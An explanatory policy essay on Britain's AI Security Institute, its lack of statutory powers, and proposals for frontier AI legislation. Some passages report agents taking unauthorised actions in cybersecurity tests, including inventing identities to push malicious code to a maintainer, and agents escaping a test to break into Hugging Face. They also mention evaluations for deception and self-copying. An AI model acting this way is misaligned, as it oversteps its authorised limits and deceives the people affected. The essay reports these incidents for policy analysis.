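# Can a government steer frontier AI with a public research taskforce instead of binding regulation?

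## What Britain set up in 2023 and which tools of government it used

In 2023 the British government hired a team of researchers to examine the most advanced AI models, but passed no law binding the companies that build them. The team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute in November of that year and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. As of December 2026, it still cannot order a company to do anything. Britain has in effect spent three years testing whether a state can influence a powerful industry through expertise, money and good relations, without regulating it.

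Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The category is vague, and *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government policy paper that founded the institute, acknowledges that the term is contested. The paper also lets the institute study narrow systems, made for one task, if their potential for harm is high. Most of the leading models come from firms headquartered in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026) by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.

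Ministers wanted a say in what these companies do because they worried, according to the founding paper, that criminals or hostile states would use AI for cyberattacks or chemical weapons, that chatbots would give biased or harmful advice, and that people might lose control of very advanced systems. They also objected that most testing of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, and nobody outside could check the results. Some tests also need secret knowledge about weapons that only governments hold. Ministers wanted AI's benefits too. The Commons committee cites OECD estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over the next decade.

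The worry about control has since become much more pressing. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs part of a letter that the institute had sent him the day before (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The institute told him that companies now use AI to build their next models and that capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, though it stressed how uncertain this was. It also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham added that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

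### Hood's four tools

The political scientist Christopher Hood proposed in *Tools of Government* (1983) that every government has four basic tools. Nodality is a government's position at the centre of information networks, which lets it collect and publish facts, warn and persuade. Authority is the legal or official power to command and forbid. Treasure is money, or anything a government can exchange like money. Organisation is its stock of people, skills, buildings and equipment.

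Hood's later co-author Helen Margetts (2015) described any policy as a mixture of the four tools, and information as the cheapest and the least bothersome to citizens. *The Policy Instrument Approaches* (2017), a summary from the International Public Policy Association, points out that the scheme treats government as a black box. It classifies the tools a government uses but leaves out the politics of why it chose them.

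Britain used three of the tools with frontier developers in 2023. The treasure was an initial £100 million. The organisation was a research team inside a ministry, with priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. The information tool consisted of published test results, an international summit, and a plan for the institute to act as a go-between. The UK government observed that competition law and worries about trade secrets limit the information rival AI companies can share with one another, and that a trusted public body could pass some of it along.

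Ministers left out one tool, authority. Hood's book separates how a government acts on the world from how it gets information, and law can serve both purposes. A government can order a company to change a product or to hand it over for inspection. The Taskforce had neither power, so it needed the companies' consent even to find out what they had built.

### From the White Paper to the AI Security Institute

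The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a White Paper (a formal statement of policy) of 29 March 2023, laid down five principles for AI across the economy:

- safety, security and robustness
- transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision

Existing regulators, such as the Financial Conduct Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office, were to apply the principles in their own fields. Ministers did not put the principles into law and at first planned no new legislation, because they feared that early rules would burden businesses. They expected eventually to give regulators a legal duty to have "due regard" to the principles, but said they would drop that plan if the scheme worked without it.

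This arrangement regulates AI by its use, so a bank that screens customers with a model answers to its financial regulator. It is much harder to decide which regulator should oversee the developer of a model with thousands of possible uses. In a case study on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, ministers conceded that a defect in one model could quickly spread to every product built on it, and that no single regulator was likely to have such models within its remit. They still judged specific regulation "premature", but suggested one legal measure, a duty to report models above a certain size. Officials would measure size by the computing power used in training, which is easier to observe than data or talent.

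The gap was visible from the start, but the White Paper presents the Taskforce, then called the Foundation Model Taskforce, as a way to build up British capability rather than to fill that gap. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on vast amounts of data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The term covers frontier models and many less capable ones.

On 24 April 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan announced an initial £100 million for the Taskforce. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* describes spending on infrastructure and on procurement for public services, with pilots to begin within six months. The stated purpose was to secure "sovereign" national capabilities and broad adoption of safe and reliable models. Safety was a real part of the plan, and Donelan called it the greatest capability the country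 could develop. But much of the argument for safety was commercial, on the grounds that people would not adopt systems they did not trust. Ministers modelled the Taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's supply of COVID-19 vaccines, and had it report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary.

The emphasis shifted toward safety in June, when the government chose Ian Hogarth as chair. Hogarth was a technology investor who had founded the concert service Songkick and co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, a key focus of the coming months would be safety research ahead of a global summit that autumn. Hogarth agreed to give up personal holdings in companies that built foundation models. The announcement also said that AI companies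 had committed to give the Taskforce "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. This public commitment, which became important later, was voluntary, and no law enforced it.

On 7 September Hogarth's team became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) described its mission as building a research team that could evaluate risk at the frontier of AI. When the body was announced less than five months earlier, its main purpose had been to help Britain build and adopt AI. Hogarth argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, or the companies would be judging their own models. His advisory board brought together AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and senior security officials, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. He called the Taskforce a start-up inside government, but constitutionally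 it was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose ministers answered for it to Parliament.

The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Governments there agreed to develop a report on the state of the science, chaired by Bengio, and the UK government turned the Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. Hogarth stayed on as chair and his researchers became its core. The department kept the Taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British AI capability, which left the institute to focus on safety.

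Ministers gave the new institute three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, carrying out basic research on safety, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. Its evaluations would test whether models could help people do harm, such as through cybercrime or biological weapons. They would also cover effects on society, the strength of models' safeguards, and signs that a model might deceive its operators or copy itself beyond their control. That autumn, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Donelan whether an AI bill would follow in the current session of Parliament. She said no, and Parliament has not passed a statute on frontier AI safety since.

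A Labour government took office in 2024 and renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In *AI Security Institute*, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle (2025) linked its work to national security and protection from crime. According to the Commons text of his statement (Parallel Parliament, 2025), the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes the change as a broadening of the institute's mandate, though some critics saw it as a narrowing.

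The latest move came in July 2026, when Burnham, newly in office, reorganised the centre of government. Markson (2026), in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*, reported the 21 July announcement of an Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which brings together Downing Street and the core of the Cabinet Office. Ministers divided the science and technology department's functions among other departments, as the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* sets out, and moved responsibility for the institute to the centre.

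The same reorganisation produced a body with a confusingly similar name, the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) introduced it on 24 July, with Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, as chair and a remit to transform public services and unlock growth. Ministers added to the confusion by again citing the vaccine unit as their model. The taskforce is separate from the AI Security Institute, though the two now sit in the same office and share an adviser. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), ministers named Leung vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the new taskforce. In purpose, Vallance's body resembles the Foundation Model Taskforce of April 2023 more than it resembles the institute that grew out of that taskforce.

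### What the institute may and may not do

The institute can test any model that a company chooses to share, and any open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It can publish its findings and advise ministers. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in April 2026 that the institute also works with companies to assess their safeguards and suggest improvements (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

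The institute cannot demand a model, require a company to report an accident, delay a release or impose a fine. Ministers stated in its founding paper that it "is not a regulator", is not responsible for release decisions and does not certify any system as safe. Its evaluations carry no pass or fail mark. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that the institute relies on companies' goodwill and that only legislation could change that. No Act of Parliament fixes the institute's existence, duties or powers. Burnham could move it between departments by ministerial statement, and a later prime minister could probably close it in the same way.

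MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee have pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release, hear about incidents, or get action when its assessment of a model differs from the company's. If the institute's scientists conclude that a new model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon, and the developer disagrees, the developer decides what to do. The scientists can tell ministers, and ministers can appeal to the company. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) records such an appeal by Narayan in October 2026: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." Burnham likewise asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the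 sand* (2026).

Parliamentarians have asked about giving the institute more powers. In July 2025 the minister Feryal Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered a question about statutory powers by restating the government's view that regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Three months later Baroness Lloyd of Effra (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, stressed the institute's commitment to scientific research into serious risks when asked about binding regulatory functions.

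### Steering, credibility, regulation and licensing

The AI Security Institute describes part of its work as an effort "to affect how AI is developed". This is close to steering, which means changing what developers build, test, disclose or release in a direction the government intends. If the institute tests a model and the company then releases it unchanged on the planned day, the government has learned about the model but has not steered the company.

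A government's influence is credible when developers expect it to hold even if cooperating means losing money or time. A company gives up little by lending out a model weeks before launch. Holding back a finished product while a rival sells one is much more expensive, but a government with credible influence could still expect the company to do it.

Binding regulation means legal duties backed by penalties or orders. The reporting duty that ministers floated in the White Paper would have qualified if Parliament had enacted it with penalties for failing to report. Licensing is a stricter form, under which a company needs permission before it trains or releases a model. A person can consistently support a legal duty to report dangerous incidents and oppose giving officials a veto over each new model.

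## The case for building public expertise before writing rules

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given at the Royal Society a week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak (2023) explained why Britain had left legal authority out of its approach. He said the country's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and gave two reasons. The first was that Britain believes in innovation, so its government would presume in favour of encouraging it. The second was that the government could not write laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". Officials could learn enough about AI to remove the second reason, but the presumption in favour of innovation would still apply.

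Sunak proposed to build the government's own ability to evaluate models instead. Ian Hogarth, who was already building it, and the Labour ministers who inherited it have since added to his case. Between them, they argue that a state that does not understand AI will write bad law, that companies should not be the only judges of their own models, that a small expert team can adapt faster than a statute, and that companies show more to a scientific partner than to an enforcer. These claims all have some truth, but they are much stronger arguments for hiring experts than for doing without a law.

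### Writing law in ignorance

According to the Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023), only one of the roughly 1,500 civil servants at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in June 2023 was a frontier AI researcher. He had three years' experience and had paused his PhD to take the job. Hogarth quoted Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who had said in May that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". Hogarth replied that this could not be true if society was to cope with the pace of progress.

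A law that requires AI companies to control dangerous capabilities has to define those capabilities, name a test for each and set the level at which the duty begins. Officials who cannot run the tests themselves must guess at the definitions or borrow them from the companies. If they guess badly, the law may burden harmless products and miss dangerous ones.

Hogarth's favourite precedent was fertility treatment. The first IVF baby was born in 1978. A committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock worked out principles for embryo research, and Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990. Hogarth told peers in September 2023 that Britain had managed this well because its universities and public bodies already understood the science (transcript in Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Large language models*, 2023). In AI, he said, the leading researchers had moved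 to private companies, and the state had to rebuild its own expertise.

Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, had raised the IVF example first at the same hearing and drew a different lesson from it. She said Parliament had taken 12 years over the Act, and "We do not have 12 years." Another witness, Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, said it annoyed him a little to hear that government lacked expertise, since he had been advising it for seven years. He also warned that a separate central team absorbs new technology quickly but struggles to spread its knowledge through the rest of an organisation. If he is right, even a brilliant institute could do little to inform the officials who draft laws and the regulators who apply them.

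Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute rejected the premise that expertise must come before rules on the day of Sunak's speech. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), he pointed to a large body of research on how AI works and on its social risks. He also said that legislators often set out values before a technology arrives, as in Europe's 1995 Data Protection Directive and laws against discrimination. He thought that by waiting, the government was letting companies determine what it could regulate.

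Mittelstadt's reply works well for familiar harms. A lender that discriminates breaks the law whether a clerk or a model made the decision, and people can see why that is wrong without understanding neural networks. The reply works less well for the risks that most worried the Taskforce. Everyone agrees that a chatbot should not help a terrorist make a pathogen, but officials cannot work out from that shared value how much help is too much, or how to measure it.

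The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that governments can change a technology's course cheaply early in its life, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and users depend on it, and change has become slow and expensive. One of his examples was the motor car. An early British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

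Sunak's argument addresses only the early half of this dilemma. The Taskforce was a sensible response to missing knowledge, because it paid people to look for harms before they happened. But it did nothing to keep the technology easy to control in the meantime, and Hogarth's evidence suggests that control was getting harder. He told the Communications and Digital Committee that GPT-3 was the only model of its scale when OpenAI trained it, and that there were now more than a hundred. Investment in companies trying to build superintelligent AI had risen from $20 million to $20 billion in a decade. He also warned that releasing an open model can be irreversible, and noted that criminals had already adapted open image generators to produce sexual images of children.

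Because governments will often be wrong, Collingridge wanted them to prefer decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to correct. A detailed code for AI safety in 2023 would have failed that test, since statutes are hard to repeal and companies build their compliance departments around them. Simple duties to report large training runs and serious accidents would have done better. They require little foresight, give ministers knowledge they lack, and can lapse after a few years if they prove useless. On balance, Collingridge's dilemma favours building expertise and taking modest legal powers early. It gives little support to waiting for full understanding, especially as Sunak never said how much understanding would be enough.

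In the same speech, Sunak acknowledged that the developers themselves "don't always fully understand what their models could become capable of". If that ignorance is a reason for caution in writing laws, it should also be a reason for caution in releasing models, yet his policy left release decisions entirely to the companies.

### Marking their own homework

The second part of Sunak and Hogarth's case was that companies should not be, as both men put it, marking their own homework. Hogarth's example was the system card for GPT-4, in which OpenAI described its safety tests and explained why it thought the model was fit for release. He called the card an earnest effort but told the Communications and Digital Committee that the arrangement was "not a tenable situation".

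Self-assessment can go wrong even when everyone is honest. By Hogarth's estimate, a leading model cost roughly $100 million to train in 2023. The company that had just spent the money chose which tests to run, how hard to push the model and what counted as a bad result, while its rivals prepared their own launches. An outside tester has no product to sell, and a government tester also has the secret knowledge that some weapons tests need. The need for that knowledge is the strongest argument for a team inside the state, and it would hold even if the companies were perfectly impartial.

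The team's neutrality was open to question. Hogarth had backed more than 50 AI start-ups and held shares in Anthropic. When he took the unpaid post, he agreed to sell holdings, which he told the Lords was "reasonably expensive", and the department's top civil servant had gone through every investment with him. The Taskforce also hired from the companies it would examine, because few other places trained people for the work.

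People have also moved from government to AI companies. Matt Clifford, vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board in 2023, later accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public research funder. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a 2026 letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance*. Sunak has become a senior adviser to Anthropic, and the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* set out the risks arising from his time in office.

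Disclosure rules and share sales can at least partly deal with conflicts like these, but the institute still depends on developers' consent. Although companies pay their financial auditors, the law requires large companies to be audited, so a firm that dislikes the questions cannot refuse. An AI developer can refuse to let the institute test its models, and it decides which model the institute sees, how early, and with how much access to the model's inner workings. Scrupulous researchers could report everything they found and still leave a misleading picture, because the companies had chosen what they looked at.

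Relying on companies for access might also make the researchers lenient, since they will want to see the next model too. The record on this is fairly reassuring. In the summer of 2026 the institute published an account of AI agents that took unauthorised actions during its cybersecurity tests. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case an agent invented online identities and tried to talk a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The institute published the account even though it relies on both companies for access and the episode was embarrassing for the institute too, because it had connected the agents to the internet and switched off some of their safeguards. Outsiders still cannot know what it has chosen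 not to publish.

### Weeks against years

Hogarth ran the Taskforce like a new company and reported its growth like one, using his researchers' combined years of frontier AI experience as the measure. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce's *Second progress report* (2023), that total rose from three years to 50 in the first 11 weeks, and to 150 by the end of October. The total measures experience rather than achievement, but results followed. About eight months after he started, Hogarth (2024) announced in *Third progress report* that the AI Safety Institute had begun testing models before their release. The institute's *Fourth progress report* reports that by May it had published its first test results and released Inspect, its testing software, for anyone to use.

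Parliament could hardly have passed a law and set up a regulator in that time. Models were also changing quickly. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. In early 2024 models completed just over 10% of the institute's apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, and by the time of the report they completed half. A test that no model can pass when a bill enters Parliament may be trivial by the time the bill becomes law, but researchers can replace the test in weeks. Narayan, the AI minister, welcomed the report and told Computer Weekly that the institute let government understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact".

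Hogarth made the argument more philosophically by quoting the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that no automatic method could make technological progress safe. Von Neumann thought the only safety available lay in "an intelligent exercise of day-to-day judgement". A statute leaves little room for that kind of judgement because it sets rules in advance.

But this compares a testing method with a legal duty, and the two can change at different speeds. Parliament could require developers to show new models to an expert body and let that body change its tests as often as it needs to. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends a similar design, with a narrow bill that leaves most details of thresholds, evaluation metrics and model access to competent authorities. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee likewise concluded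 in November 2026 that regulation would have to become more flexible to keep pace. Delegation gives officials wide discretion over an industry and leaves companies unsure what the rules will require next year, but the need for flexibility is still mainly an argument about how to write a law.

The pace of AI is also a problem for people who want to legislate only once the evidence is in. Suppose the institute finds something alarming and ministers then take two years to pass a law and bring it into force. If performance doubles every eight months, it would increase eightfold before the law applied. The trend may not hold, and performance on a test is not the same as danger. But even if an expert team can raise the alarm within weeks, the government can't use new powers to respond until Parliament grants them.

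### Partners and enforcers

A research taskforce may also learn more from companies than a regulator would, even though the regulator has more power. A developer that finds a weakness in its safeguards can show it to the taskforce's scientists and get help fixing it. Showing the same weakness to a regulator may provide evidence for a fine, so the developer's lawyers will advise it to answer the regulator's questions precisely and volunteer nothing.

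Sunak presented this as something Britain had already achieved. He said the companies had trusted the UK, and no other country, with "privileged access to their models". That was slightly premature. Four days later, Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second report that his team had been working with the companies since June "to secure" that access. By February 2024, though, testing had begun, and Hogarth published endorsements of the institute from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

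The companies' practical cooperation is better evidence than their praise, since they have little reason to dislike a body that cannot fine them. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary projects in which its researchers look for vulnerabilities in Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems and help to strengthen the safeguards. The institute says the work both informs governments about risk and improves the companies' security. The lawyer Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that the developers provided deep access to their systems for this work. When Narayan defended the voluntary system to Parliament in July 2026, he said, according to eWeek, that the institute was receiving recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

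A company has good reason to agree to these projects, because skilled attackers probe its product and it can fix the flaws they find before anyone else exploits them. Disclosing an accident is less clearly in its interest. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, Onwurah had to ask the minister what reporting requirements existed, in her September letter for the House of Commons. OpenAI had disclosed that incident itself, which counts in favour of the voluntary system, but nobody knows how many incidents companies have kept quiet.

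Britain's experience cannot show whether an enforcer would have learned less, because Britain has never had one for frontier AI. Aviation offers a useful comparison, because American pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA rather than to the aviation regulator. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported this way. Pilots speak more freely to a body that will not punish them, as the partnership argument predicts. But aviation is one of the most heavily regulated industries in the world, and part of the scheme's appeal is protection from penalties that would not exist without a regulator.

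A government could assign research and enforcement to separate agencies. The Tony Blair Institute fears that regulatory duties would damage the AI Security Institute's standing as a trusted technical body. That is a reason to give enforcement to another agency, but it doesn't settle whether any agency should have that power. Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer who responded to Sunak's speech, wanted to try cooperation first. He wanted independent researchers to study accident data from driverless cars, and told the University of Oxford that "there may be a need for regulation" if the companies refused to share it.

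### What Hogarth thought about regulation

Hogarth already supported regulation when he took the job. In April 2023, two months before his appointment, he published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* in the Financial Times, an essay about the race to build AI that can do any task a human can, and then far more (Hogarth, 2023). He wrote that a few private companies were making decisions that could affect every life on Earth, without democratic oversight. He had signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing models more powerful than GPT-4. He also wrote that he "would support significant regulation by governments", along with a plan to turn the leading companies into something like CERN, the intergovernmental physics laboratory.

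His most radical proposal was a thought experiment he called the Island. Researchers would pursue the most powerful systems only inside one highly secure facility, cut off from outside networks. All other attempts would be illegal, and a system could leave for commercial use only when it was provably safe. Narrowly useful AI would face lighter rules, like those for new medicines. He also thought governments had a window "through 2023" to take control by regulating access to the advanced chips developers needed.

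None of this suggests he thought governments should wait. He believed the companies' leaders would welcome state intervention, because many had admitted to him in private that they had no way to slow down together. If so, a testing team that relied on their goodwill could not solve the problem he described, because it could not assure a developer that wanted to slow down but feared its rivals that they would slow down too.

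As chair, Hogarth wrote about building a team and said little about law, but he never claimed that the team made law unnecessary. He told the Lords that his task was to help ministers "get to grips with the appropriate guardrails", and the Frontier AI Taskforce's second report calls the research team "a crucial step towards meaningful accountability and governance". Even an industry witness, Stability AI's head of public policy Ben Brooks, told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that developers of the most powerful models would in future have to go through an evaluation before releasing them.

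Sunak, by contrast, had said that Britain would not rush to regulate and would "instead" build expertise. Hogarth saw expertise as the start of governing these companies, whereas in Sunak's version it could substitute for rules for as long as ministers liked. The four arguments fit Hogarth's view better. They support learning before fixing technical standards and keeping government scientists on good terms with developers, but none of them is a reason why the learning should never lead to a law.

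Ministers have since moved towards his version. In September 2026 Narayan said that testing AI was not enough and that countries had to build up their defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). The following month he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but not to rely on law alone (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). His example was the factory inspectorate of 1833. Earlier laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little, he said, because the state could not enforce them. Parliament then created four inspectors for thousands of mills.

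The history supports his point that a law is close to useless without competent people behind it. But when Parliament created the inspectors in the Factory Act of 1833, it also gave them the right to enter a working mill without the owner's consent, so they did not depend on the mill owners' goodwill.

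## The case for statutory powers over frontier developers

Supporters of a frontier AI law want the state to have a right equivalent to that of the 1833 inspectors, who could enter a mill uninvited. Most of them admire the institute, which lacks this right. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee calls its work "invaluable" but complains that companies control what the institute sees and decide what happens after it finds a danger. The MPs believe a government that answers to Parliament should decide which risks society should accept.

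Voluntary access may also fail with the developers whose models the government most needs to see. A careful developer with a safe model loses little by sharing it, but one that is short of money, or has cut its testing to beat a rival to market, has much more reason to refuse. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, told the Lords in January 2026 that voluntary approaches were already failing. He asked for "binding legislation with clear mandates, not advisory powers", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026).

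### The proposals of 2023

In August 2023, before the Bletchley summit, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023) urged ministers to include a tightly focused AI bill in that autumn's King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative programme. The committee's MPs feared that, with an election approaching, Britain might otherwise go three years without an AI statute, and that the EU's AI Act would become the standard everyone followed.

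The bill they had in mind was modest. Their main example of what it might include was the duty on existing regulators to have "due regard" to the White Paper's principles. That duty would have helped a financial regulator deal with a bank's chatbot, but it would not have let anyone inspect a frontier model.

In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues, 2023) had proposed a much more ambitious scheme, with rules for the developers themselves. Some of its two dozen authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. One was Jade Leung, then at OpenAI, whom ministers have since made vice-chair of the institute.

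The paper gives three reasons why rules on AI use are not enough. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, sometimes after release, when users find new ways to work with a model. Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model they have released. Models also spread quickly, because thieves can copy them and some developers publish them for download. A regulator who waits for a harmful use may therefore act too late to contain the model.

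Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to set safety standards, make developers register and report their work, and have a way to enforce the standards. For enforcement, they discussed a supervisory authority that could investigate and punish companies that broke the rules, or a state licence requirement.

### One model from training to release

Under a registration rule, a company planning to train its largest model yet would have to tell a regulator before starting, and describe the size of the training run and the security around it. The paper's example of a trigger is 10^26 computing operations. Registration would not slow the company down much, but the government would know about the model in advance. At present, the institute finds out when the company chooses to tell it.

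During training, the company would report test results and any surprises. Before release, it would have to assess whether the model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and let outsiders check the assessment. The safety standards would cover matters that companies now decide for themselves, such as which abilities to test, how hard to try to draw them out, and whether to switch off the model's safeguards during testing.

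The standards would also specify how the results determine a model's release. A model with no sign of severe risk could be released with ordinary precautions. A riskier one might go only to vetted customers, and one whose dangers nobody knew how to control would stay unreleased. The company would apply these rules itself under a supervisory authority, and face penalties for applying them badly. A licensing regime would instead bar it from releasing the model, or perhaps even training it, until officials agreed.

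After release, the company would keep watching for new risks, repeat its assessment when it found any, and restrict or withdraw the model if necessary. The developer of an open-weight model cannot restrict or withdraw it after release, so it has to rely entirely on the assessment it makes beforehand.

Anderljung and colleagues were wary of licensing. They thought requiring licences for the models of 2023 could impose burdens out of proportion to the risk, and that governments should reserve licensing for the most dangerous work, where other methods looked inadequate.

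Most of the remaining duties resemble promises the companies have already made. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, notes that developers have agreed to identify and manage risks, to test before deployment, and to be open with governments about how they do it, and proposes "that we properly enforce this". The argument is a good one on compliance costs, since a company that keeps its word should have little extra to do. Turning the promises into law would still take work, because the companies wrote them loosely and a prosecutor would need to know what counts as adequate testing. Companies might also promise less in future if they expected each promise to become a legal duty.

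### What a test can assure

The Ada Lovelace Institute is a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society. In *Safety first?* (2024), its researchers Matt Davies, Andrew Strait and Michael Birtwistle argued that evaluations could not show that a model was safe, and that the AI Safety Institute lacked the powers to make up for this.

The usual methods are benchmarking, which scores a model on a fixed set of tasks, and red-teaming, in which experts try to make it misbehave. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* quotes the three researchers' judgement that such methods are "easy to manipulate". A developer can train a model on questions like those in the benchmark. A red team that fails to break the safeguards in two weeks has not shown that a criminal with six months would fail too. Safety also depends on the setting, so a hospital cannot judge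 from good laboratory results whether it can rely on the model for advice about doses.

The government's scientists have never claimed otherwise. The UK government gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI, which it can do by giving good warnings. Assuring the public that a product is safe is a bigger task. The public should not take much comfort from government tests if the experts could neither insist on seeing the product nor stop its sale.

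UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI* reports that the think tank suggested giving regulators powers to scrutinise models and their applications, and possibly to block releases that appear unsafe. Strait, its associate director, thought evaluations were worth funding but warned policymakers to be "wary about basing policy decisions on them alone". In August 2025 the think tank set five tests for a British AI bill. MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025) reports that they include who decides what "safe AI" means, how the government could know whether a system is safe to deploy, and what regulators could do if it is not. The think tank's templates were aviation and medicines, where the state already has answers to these questions.

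But part of this argument also counts against licensing. If today's tests cannot show that a model is safe, giving a regulator the power to license models will not change that. A drug trial measures one medicine against one disease, but no trial could cover everything people use an AI model for, such as writing letters, debugging software and asking about chest pain.

The best reply is that the public now bears the risk when a company releases a model after inconclusive tests. A law could put the burden on the company, which would have to explain before release why it believes the model is safe enough. This seems right for help with biological weapons, where one mistake could kill a great many people. But if the requirement also covered bad advice or biased answers, it would keep useful products off the market for years while researchers argued about how to measure those problems.

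### The ten gaps in Britain's framework

The fullest British case for a law came in November 2026, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, published *Guardrails for growth*. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), MPs began five weeks earlier, on 13 October, by hearing former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain why they had left over safety concerns. The same day, they put that evidence to current staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind.

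The MPs identified ten gaps in the British framework and made recommendations on each. They thought the country might need five kinds of measure at once: targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies for people whose rights are breached, criminal penalties for misusing models to do harm, and an international convention. A research body could do useful work on most of the gaps without new law, but could not fully close any of them.

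The first item on their list is that no one has defined acceptable harm. The institute can measure how much a model helps a novice plan a biological attack, but deciding how much help is tolerable is a political choice. Ministers could already set a threshold in a policy paper. Developers would still be free to use their own, however, so a binding threshold requires a law.

Access to models is a simpler case, because the MPs define the gap as a lack of statutory powers. A useful power would have to cover models that a company uses only internally, and specify how long testers get and whether they may examine a version without safeguards. Ministers also have a weaker tool that would need no bill. Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, reports that the Commons science committee proposed in 2024 that the government name any developer that refused access before release and publish its reasons. This might work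 on a company that cares about its reputation in Britain.

The committee also found too little independent verification of companies' safety claims. The institute can do a good deal of this verification by agreement, and commercial evaluators can do more, but the company can control what outsiders get to read. Byrne, who chairs the committee, told the Prime Minister in November that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Earlier in that session, Burnham made independent verification one of his principles for AI and suggested that experts might work inside the laboratories. A law could set who chooses those experts and what a company may remove from their reports.

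A related gap is the lack of safety evidence before release. The institute could publish a template for a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and invite companies to follow it. Good companies probably would, but only a law could make the others produce one. Parliament would have to word that duty carefully. The committee's summary uses the phrase "safety-proof evidence", and no frontier model could pass if that meant strict proof.

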